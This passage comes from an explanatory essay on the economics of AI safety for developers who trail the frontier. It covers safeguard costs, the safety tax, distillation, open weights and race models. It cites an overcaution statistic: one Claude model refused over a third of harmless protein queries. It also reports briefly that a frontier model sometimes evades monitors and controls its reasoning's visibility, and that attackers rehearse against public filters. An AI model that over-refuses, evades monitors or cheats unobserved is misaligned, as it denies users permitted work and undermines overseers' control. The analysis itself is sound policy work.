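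The comparison with carbon is probably too pessimistic about large countries, though. Climate change is slow, and most of the damage from any one country's emissions happens elsewhere. A pandemic that began with a misused model could reach the developer's own country within weeks. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with so much at stake that they will provide a public good whether or not others contribute. The United States and China may have that much at stake, but a start-up doesn't. The paper adds that great powers acting separately may still race each other.

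Some safeguards reduce both kinds of harm. Burning less coal reduces both smoke and carbon dioxide, while a filter on the chimney removes only the smoke. Similarly, making a model follow instructions more reliably helps customers and may also make it easier to control, but teaching it to avoid rude language does little to prevent a catastrophe. The same paper gives some grounds for optimism, because safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food mostly began as national responses to local problems and later contributed to international standards. But accidents in those industries were small enough to learn from, which may not be true of the worst AI risks.

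### When it is too late to clean up

Arrow and his co-authors accepted that some pollutants follow the curve. They objected to growing first and cleaning up later mainly because of natural resources. A country can treat clean air as an amenity and buy it later, but it needs its soil, water and forests to grow. If it ruins them first, it may never earn the income to repair them.

They also warned that environmental damage often comes abruptly. An ecosystem can absorb disturbances up to a certain size, which ecologists call its resilience. A larger one can push it into a different state, as when farmland becomes desert, and it may not recover. Resilience is hard to measure, so people often learn where the limit was only after crossing it.

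An AI catastrophe would be the extreme case, since nobody can clean up after an extinction.

Smaller harms can also be hard to reverse if the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall them. Published weights persist like carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere after emissions end. A developer that publishes one poorly safeguarded model a year for five years and then reforms leaves five such models in circulation.

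Most people will abandon old models for better ones, which limits the damage old models do. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after it is outdated, and it may become more dangerous over time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, raises the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models already released much better at hacking.

Arrow and colleagues wanted growth to come with stricter environmental policy, and they wanted governments to be cautious because the warning signs are so unreliable. AI developers look for warning signs by testing models before release. But Pilz, Heim and Brown caution in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

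### Why ever poorer developers can catch up

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls very quickly, whereas a coal-fired power station has never become cheap enough for a household to build. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that labels pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of images, with 93% accuracy. Training it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

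They describe the relationship between money and performance like this:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get better. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. In the figures Pilz and colleagues cite, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for the image task halved every nine months. Together, these rates divide the cost of the task by about 3.6 each year, close to what the ImageNet prices imply.

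The falling cost of AI performance has two effects. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and poorer developers follow as the cost falls. The leaders can stay ahead if better performance remains useful, particularly since they also keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year.

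The access effect makes the timing problem worse for latecomers. Suppose developers pay for serious safeguards only once they have $50 million a year to spend, and a dangerous capability costs $500 million to reach when it is new. At first, every developer that can afford the capability also pays for safeguards. If the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 each year, it drops below $50 million in just under two years. After that, a developer can afford the capability before its budget reaches the level at which it starts paying for safeguards.

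Nobody knows exactly how fast the computing needed to match today's models is falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, one for running models and three for training them, and finds that the computing needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computing so far, which is the more relevant comparison for latecomers. The factor of 60 depends on subjective weights, and the median is 16. A hundredfold drop would take about five years at a factor of 2.5 a year, 20 months at 16, and less than 14 months at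 60.

Anyone who wants to use a model, for good or ill, also has to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of getting a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. Someone with little money can therefore soon afford the capabilities that were at the frontier last year, but not those at the frontier today.

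The gap between rich and poor developers may eventually shrink too, according to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold each year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms make both developers' money go 3.9 times as far each year. Each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is

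loss = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the computing used in training. Every tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the loss that remains above 1.7, so extra computing helps less and less. By this formula, the leader's advantage peaks after about three years. After ten years it has fallen by more than half, even though the leader is then spending about 340,000 times as much.

However, loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how useful or dangerous it is, and models with similar loss can differ greatly in what they can do. In contests such as hacking, a slight advantage may be enough to win. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are also unsure whether their result applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, both now important ways of training leading models. Their data on prices supported convergence, but their data on model size were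 inconclusive.

If they are right, there is a limited "governance window" in which a few large developers are far ahead and can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that this window also lets a small group accumulate power.

### The least careful developer

As more developers reach a dangerous capability, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is careless. Suppose there are ten such developers. A careful one has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. (These numbers are invented.)

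| Developers | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Ten careful | 1.0% |
| Nine careful, one careless | 5.9% |
| Nine twice as careful as before, one careless | 5.4% |
| Nine perfectly safe, one careless | 5.0% |
| Nine careful, one careless but with half the risk | 3.4% |

One careless developer among ten makes a catastrophe almost six times as likely. The nine careful developers cannot compensate, because they have very little risk left to remove. By contrast, if one country refuses to cut its carbon emissions, others can cut more of theirs.

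Misuse can be even more lopsided, because criminals can choose which model to ask. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want help with a serious crime, that careful developers' models refuse 99.9% of them, and that the careless developer's model refuses half. If these people spread evenly across the ten models, about 51 get help. If they all go to the careless developer, 500 do, and the other nine developers can't reduce that number by changing their own models.

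Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, sorted public goods by whether they depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. He found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. This makes sense because nobody can leave the work to others when one person's neglect spoils the result for everyone.

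That is encouraging only if every developer wants the good enough to pay for its share. A latecomer that takes only a tenth of the harm into account may still neglect safety, even if it knows that everyone else's efforts depend on its own. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder, and AI developers do not know how much safety is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which groups had to provide a public good without being told exactly how much was enough. The uncertainty was especially damaging in weakest-link groups, where others could not make up for one person's low contribution.

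Some parts of AI safety depend on the least careful developer, but progress in safety research often depends on whoever makes the largest effort, because a single discovery can help everyone if its inventors share it. A latecomer then does little harm by skipping this research, provided it uses what others find.

### Can stronger models protect people from weaker ones?

A latecomer's model may also do less harm than its capabilities suggest, because frontier developers already have stronger ones that defenders can use. This argument is probably strongest in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues explain that a defender with a better model could find software flaws before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. Even if latecomers' models become almost as good, a developer with more computing power can run many more copies for defence.

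The argument is much weaker for biology. A model that is very good at predicting how proteins behave may still not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model. Many useful defences depend little on having a better model. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

The argument may fail completely for loss of control, because defenders can't use a stronger model if nobody knows how to control it. A responsible frontier developer might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, but falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build it. Toner explicitly excludes loss of control from the case for relying on adaptation. Stronger models also do little for the latecomer's own users, such as someone who gets bad medical advice from a cheap chatbot.

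Where defence works, it takes time. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software and latecomers can match the frontier's hacking ability after six months, the hospitals are exposed for a year. If the lag were two years, they would finish in time. Gundlach and colleagues mention in *The Price of Progress* that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a few months to a year. A software company can issue an urgent fix in that time, but a country probably cannot build new vaccine factories.

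Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by forecasting dangerous ones earlier, so that defenders can start sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

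The size of frontier developers' advantage matters as well as the length of the lag. The advantage is largest over individuals and small groups, and much smaller over a state or large company that can train nearly equal models, so the argument is more reassuring about hobbyists than about a company like Alibaba. The advantage also shrinks if frontier developers slow down to work on safety while latecomers do not. If frontier developers speed up instead, they keep their lead but reach new dangers sooner, with no stronger model to defend against their own.

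## What does it cost a latecomer to safeguard a model?

Safeguards cost a developer money in four ways. Some costs are fixed, such as hiring a safety team and working out how to test for dangerous abilities. Others recur with each new model, including safety training, testing and any delay to the release. Filters and monitors add to the cost of every query because they use computing power. The developer also loses revenue when its model refuses a paying customer's request, or when it keeps private the weights that would have attracted users.

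Only some of these costs are lower for a smaller company. A filter that uses 1% more computing adds 1% to any company's computing bill, but a team of 50 safety researchers costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google.

### Filters have become much cheaper to run

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two smaller models, called classifiers, that the company placed around its chatbot, Claude. One screens the user's message, and the other screens Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the system refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, up from 14% without the classifiers.

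This protection increased the computing needed to answer queries by 23.7%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more per million queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that both increases made the system less practical to deploy, so they set out to reduce them.

| System | Extra computing | Ordinary queries refused |
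| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classifiers, one for questions and one for answers (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier that reads both together | About 36% | |
| A small classifier first, a large one if needed | About 7% | |
| A probe first, larger classifiers if needed (2026) | About 1% | 0.05% |

(The two middle figures for computing follow from the cost ratios in the 2026 paper and are approximate, since the systems guarded different versions of Claude.)

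Having the filter read questions and answers together made it harder to fool but more expensive to run. Most of the later saving came from running the expensive classifier on only some of the traffic. In the third system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one, and only about a tenth of the traffic went on to the large one, so together they cost about 43% of what the large one would have cost on all traffic. The last system begins with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer, so the first check costs almost nothing.

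The 1% covers protection against a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring what a model does on its own takes more work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let the model use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of this monitoring as "significant". Cheap filters are therefore probably enough for a latecomer that sells a chatbot, but one that sells agents has to spend more.

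### What safety training does to a model's abilities

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method to avoid this, defines the safety tax on reasoning as

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that making a model safer can make it much worse at reasoning. It tested models whose training in step-by-step reasoning had weakened their refusals. Further training on examples of refusals made the models safer again, but lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.2 points in one model and 14.6 in another. A gentler set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but also did less to restore safety. A 15-point loss would seriously hurt a latecomer that competes by selling a nearly-as-good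 model at a low price.

Later work suggests that much of this loss comes from poor technique. Developers often take safety examples from another model or from human writers, and the examples don't resemble how the model being trained would reason. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that first rewrites the examples to fit the model. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset and 21.2% higher on another, and the models were just as safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier attempts that a slight loss usually remains.

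Most of these experiments add brief safety training to a finished model. Frontier developers can work on safety throughout training, and OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. But Astra is also more capable overall, so this does not show that its safety training had no drawbacks.

### Testing, staff and delay

Developers seldom publish what it costs to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The closest figures come from tests of Anthropic's filters. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across a whole set of forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, which is roughly $470,000 of labour at an assumed $100 an hour. Testing the 2026 version took another 1,700 hours, or $170,000 at the same rate.

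A start-up that can pay for a frontier-scale training run can afford to test a filter by attacking it. But to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a developer also needs specialists who know how weapons are made, and perhaps laboratory trials with volunteers.

Staff are probably a larger expense, but companies reveal little about how many people work on safety. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Another possible measure is the share of a company's published papers that deal with safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* calculates that share but warns that its connection to a company's real priorities is dubious. Companies may also publish safety work more readily than work that helps competitors.

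Headcounts can also change quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety-related projects. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

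The delay may well cost more than the staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If 100 employees cost $1 million each a year, which is a guess, they cost about 0.15% of annual revenue. If a new model that would have raised sales by 10% arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses nearly $800 million in sales, or about 1.2% of annual revenue.

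The same delay would cost a company with $200 million in revenue about $2.3 million, which is also 1.2%. By this simple estimate, delay costs large and small companies a similar share of their revenue. But it does more harm to a start-up that has to release a model before its money runs out.

### Customers who get refused

A refusal rate that averages 0.05% can be much higher for specialists. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of hard but harmless chemistry questions. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports on three versions of Claude screening protein sequences for danger.

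| Model | Toxins it refused to assess | Harmless proteins it refused to assess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of harmless proteins, so a drug company using it would have to do that work some other way. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins but only about a sixth as many harmless proteins. The amount of business a developer loses therefore depends on how well its model tells toxins from harmless proteins, as well as on how strict the developer wants to be. A latecomer that copies a frontier developer's rules but has a cruder classifier may lose more customers for the same protection. It could avoid this by turning the filter off for biologists, but their accounts would also be the most useful to someone planning an attack.

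### The same $50 million at two companies

Suppose, for illustration, that a serious safety programme costs $50 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. Suppose also that every company cares equally about safety and will spend up to 2% of its revenue on it.

| Revenue | The most it will spend | Can it buy the programme? | Share of revenue it spends |
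| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $4 million | No | 0% |
| $2.5 billion | $50 million | Just | 2% |
| $10 billion | $200 million | Yes | 0.5% |
| $67 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate) | $1.3 billion | Yes | 0.07% |

The companies have identical priorities, but the one with $200 million in revenue spends nothing on safety because it is too small to buy something that comes in only one size. The company with $10 billion spends 0.5%. Comparing only these two could make safety look like a luxury good, but a luxury's share of revenue would keep rising as companies grew. Here the share jumps once and then falls among the larger companies.

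Real safety programmes can be scaled down, so the small company would probably spend its $4 million on the parts it could afford. It would then be spending 2% of its revenue on safety, four times the share of the $10 billion company, and still have a less safe model.

Either a $46 million subsidy or a way to get the same protection for $4 million would solve the small company's problem. The second is possible if other people have already done most of the work.

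### What a latecomer can take ready-made

Much of that work is public. Anthropic has published the design of its filters, including the order in which the classifiers run and how it trained the probes. Google has published similar work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which also discusses research in which a probe backed by a larger classifier achieves most of the larger classifier's accuracy with little more computing than the probe alone. The approach also works on models that anyone can download. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested staged monitoring on one of these, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and got about the same accuracy as the full monitor with a fraction of the computing.

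A latecomer can also download a finished filter. Several developers publish "guard" models that judge whether a message is harmful, and others can build on them. Exstill, a chip start-up, trained its own guard in six languages. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that it scores within a point of the best open guard and flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Exstill made the guard to promote a chip that so far exists only as a design, but by the paper's figures the guard also runs on a standard Nvidia processor, where it judges a message in at most about 40 milliseconds. If a chip company can produce a competitive guard as a side project, a company that trains large language models can too.

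Test material is often free as well. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A latecomer can use the same conversations to check that its filter doesn't flag so many that it annoys customers.

Attackers can download free filters and tests too. They can practise getting past a filter on a private copy for as long as they like, without anyone noticing the failed attempts. Developers can also train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, until it passes without being much safer. A latecomer that relies on public material will probably stop careless and casual misuse, but it needs its own tests to protect against a determined expert.

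### Does safety survive copying?

A latecomer can make its model more capable by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher and the latecomer's model the student. If the teacher is carefully safeguarded, we might expect the student to learn its caution along with its skills.

Distillation can weaken a student model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) began with students that already refused harmful requests and distilled harmless tasks into them. The students became more willing to answer harmful requests, mainly because of their chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. When only the teacher's side used the template, the student lost very little safety. A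 developer that knows this can avoid much of the damage by changing the format, which costs almost nothing.

Deliberately distilling safety works better, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Small teachers also tended to make large students worse at ordinary tasks. A latecomer therefore can't just choose the most capable model available as a teacher and expect its own model to behave the same way.

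Other researchers have looked for ways to repair a model that has lost its refusals, often because a company fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model for a new task. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) trains a student model to match the original model on harmful prompts, which the original still refuses, and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks, where it has the new skill. The company already has both models, so the method requires no help from a frontier developer.

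*SafeGene* (2026) instead distils a safe model's behaviour into a small add-on that developers can reuse with other models. *SafeSteer* (2026) does without an outside teacher altogether. It compares a model's internal state on harmful and harmless instructions, finds the direction d in which they differ, and adds that direction at every step:

h* = h + d

Here h is the original internal state and h* is the altered one. The altered model would make a poor product because it refuses everything, including harmless requests. But it teaches refusals reliably, and the student copies it only on the words that matter for safety.

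These methods cost a latecomer little compared with training the model. They mostly teach a model to refuse recognisably harmful prompts, which is the easiest part of safety to copy. A model that refuses such prompts in a test can still give harmful answers to a skilled attacker, or cheat on a long task when nobody is monitoring it.

Latecomers also face a practical obstacle to learning safety from the leaders' models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites evidence that the success of distillation can depend more on how similar the teacher and student models are than on how strong the teacher is. Distillation can also work better when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for several possible next words, instead of only on the word the teacher produced. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open-weight model, but a company that sells access to a private model need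 not reveal them. Latecomers may therefore find it easiest to learn from other latecomers' models.

### What a latecomer has to build for itself

Security is harder to copy than a training method. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, said it put off training a new model for over a month to make its weights harder to steal. This may be part of the delay that Amodei described later. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

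OpenAI's precautions for Astra included isolating the systems on which it developed the model, encrypting saved copies, monitoring everything the model did inside the company, and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. A latecomer can easily learn what these precautions are, but to adopt them it has to rebuild its own computer systems and persuade its researchers to accept the inconvenience.

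Monitoring also needs people. Software can flag a suspicious account, but someone has to decide whether its owner is a criminal or a legitimate user, such as a chemistry teacher, and then act. If software flags 0.05% of queries, a service with 100 million queries a day would have 50,000 flagged daily, while one with a million would have 500. The smaller service needs fewer reviewers, but it still needs a few who understand biology and hacking. It also gets fewer real attacks, so its staff have less to learn from.

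These skills go out of date. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. If a latecomer copies last year's monitor for a model as capable as Astra, the monitor may not work as well as it did on older models. The latecomer needs staff who can tell when it has stopped working.

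### Why latecomers publish their weights

Suppose a latecomer's model is almost as good as the best one, but hardly anyone has heard of the company. If it sells access over the internet, it has to pay for enough computers to serve customers and persuade them to trust it with their data. If it publishes the weights, customers can immediately try the model on their own machines without sending their data to the company. Cloud companies will run the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Outside programmers write tools for it and adapt it to languages and trades that the company knows nothing about. The company can then sell support, custom versions, or a hosted service to users who discovered it through the free model.

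A frontier developer gains less from publishing its best model, since customers already come to it and pay for access that nobody else can offer. It would also lose much of that income. A latecomer has little of this income to lose, so publishing may be good business for it even if it cares about safety as much as the leaders do.

But publishing the weights rules out safeguards that depend on the developer's own servers, including the filters that now cost Anthropic about 1%. The latecomer can publish a guard model next to the main one, but users decide whether to switch it on. Monitoring would therefore cost a company whose strategy depends on open weights far more than 1%, because it would have to give up that strategy. But such a company saves the money that Anthropic spends on preventing theft, because anyone can already download its weights for free.

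The remaining safeguards have to be in the model's weights, where fine-tuning can weaken them. Developers have usually added refusals near the end of training, but safeguards built in earlier seem to last longer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* describes SafeLM, a model whose developers built safety into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. SafeLM stayed safe through later fine-tuning.

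Pretraining is the most expensive stage, so a latecomer that has already finished it won't want to start again. *Can Native Safety Travel?* therefore tries to distil the safety of a small safety-pretrained model into other models of the same size or larger. If the distilled safety proves as durable as SafeLM's, one organisation could pay for safe pretraining once and many latecomers could benefit.

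Surviving ordinary fine-tuning is a modest standard, however. A safeguard that meets it protects a hospital or software company that adapts a model without meaning to make it dangerous. Someone who wants a dangerous model can train on harmful examples for as long as it takes, and SafeLM's durability under ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it would survive that. An add-on like SafeGene's is even easier to defeat, because a user can leave it out.

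### Does the tax rise as models become more capable?

The figures so far describe models from 2025 and 2026. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) offers a way to think about later ones. He asks how much safety, S, a developer needs to avert the danger at each level of capability, C. If S and C are both measured as the total investment needed, in dollars or months of research, the safety tax is S/C. A developer that has put $500 million into capability and needs to put $50 million into safety pays a tax of 10%.

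Some problems are "once-and-done". After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could put up much larger buildings at little extra cost, so S levels off while C keeps growing. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where every advance gives attackers new targets and S keeps rising. Many problems are a mixture and require one large effort, then a small permanent cost.

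Filters that block questions about weapons seem to involve both a one-time expense and an ongoing one. Anthropic did the expensive research, and the added cost of running the filters fell from 24% to 1% in about a year. Monitoring agents looks more like an ongoing problem, because OpenAI is spending more on it while Astra has become harder to monitor.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle of a technology's development, because weak systems need little safety work and researchers will have worked out how to make the technology safe by the time it is mature. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks the peak's height matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives. Developers could easily agree to a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but they would need extraordinary coordination if safety ever required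 a thousand times as much investment as capability.

It is tempting to assume that latecomers pay a lower tax because the leaders have already done the research. But the cost of capability falls too. Take the developer above, and suppose that a year later the same capability costs a latecomer 3.6 times less, or $139 million. (The factor of 3.6 comes from the older image-recognition figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, and the other numbers are made up.)

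| Share of the safety work it can copy for free | What it still has to pay | Safety tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50 million | 36% |
| Half | $25 million | 18% |
| 72% | $14 million | 10% |
| 90% | $5 million | 3.6% |

The latecomer has to copy almost three-quarters of the safety work just to face the same tax as the leader did. It may manage that for refusals and filters, but probably not for security and trained staff, which are a growing part of what the most capable models need.

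The safety standards for the world's leading systems may also differ from the minimum for everyone else, as Cotton-Barratt notes. A latecomer might need fewer safeguards if defenders already have stronger models, but it may need more if it publishes its weights.

How far a latecomer is behind matters most near the peak. A developer two years behind can wait for the leaders to solve a safety problem and publish the solution, but one three months behind may reach the same capability before there is a solution to copy.

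## Does a developer that is behind gain by cutting safety?

How much a safeguard hurts a developer commercially also depends on its rivals. A two-month delay can lose a developer the market if a rival is close to releasing a similar model, but otherwise matters little. Economists study such situations with game theory. They specify what each developer can choose and what it may win or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In several of these game-theory models, a developer slightly behind gains by cutting safety, or leads the front-runner to cut it, while one far behind gains little from cutting it.

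### The first models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

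A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a firm may have little enmity because being first brings only a small advantage or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

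Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 0.1 (0.9 minus 0.8). The laggard can beat that by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.5, which gives it about a 50% chance of receiving 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of receiving 0.5, which is worth only 0.4 on average, so the laggard does better by cutting safety and winning.

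The leader can prevent this by reducing its own safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. To win, the laggard would then have to cut its safety below 0.3, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (a 60% chance of receiving 0.5). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake, and the leader wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

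| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The laggard never builds anything here, but the threat that it might is the reason the leader cuts safety.

The weaker team cuts safety more if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, each then chooses a safety equal to its capability divided by 1.5. The stronger team in the example still chooses 0.6, but the weaker one chooses 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of zero in that case, 42% when every team knows all the capabilities, and 56% when each team knows only its own.

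Later researchers replaced the single choice with a longer race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round, and those working safely may switch to unsafe work when they see careless rivals pulling ahead.

### Dividing computing power between safety and performance

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody can buy a better position. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager dropped that assumption in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

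performance = B·(computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A·(computing spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The exponents α and β measure how well extra computing turns into safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a safety of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one.

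A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance, so a developer that is behind always has some chance. The winner receives a prize of 1, but a disaster cancels the prize and leaves every developer with a loss. Any developer can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, while only the winner can in another version.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing improves safety if θ is less than α/β and reduces it if θ is greater. In other words, it helps only if making powerful systems safe does not become too much harder as they improve. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a fall in price lets each developer double its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the better performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to about 86%. If θ is 0.5,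 the chance rises from 90% to about 91%.

Jensen and colleagues also tested what happens when one of two developers gets computing at half price. Giving the discount to the more careful developer, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, often backfires when that developer is only somewhat more careful. Its rival falls further behind and moves computing from safety to performance, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for it.

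Subsidising the careful developer is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If either developer can cause one, this rule fails. When "careful" instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. The subsidy reduces the pressure on that developer to take risks, and the careful one won't cut much safety to keep up.

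If the developers are equally careful but one is better at producing performance, which one to subsidize depends on θ. When θ is high, a modest subsidy does more good going to the leader, who can then compete a little less hard. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it does more good going to the laggard. An enormous subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This last result assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that gained from better performance even without rivals would still have a reason to keep improving it.

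Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game on a computer for many combinations of numbers, so there may be exceptions. They also had to assume the shape of the safety equation, for which there was much less evidence than for the performance equation. Jensen concludes in a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than an unconditional one.

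### How far behind is too far?

According to the same summary, a small lead can be worse than no lead, since a laggard close behind may be able to catch up by trading safety for performance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when that happens. They model two countries that want to be first to use a new technology, such as a weapon that relies on AI. Both learn more about it over time. In each period, a country can wait, use a safer but weaker version, or use a stronger version that is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster for both.

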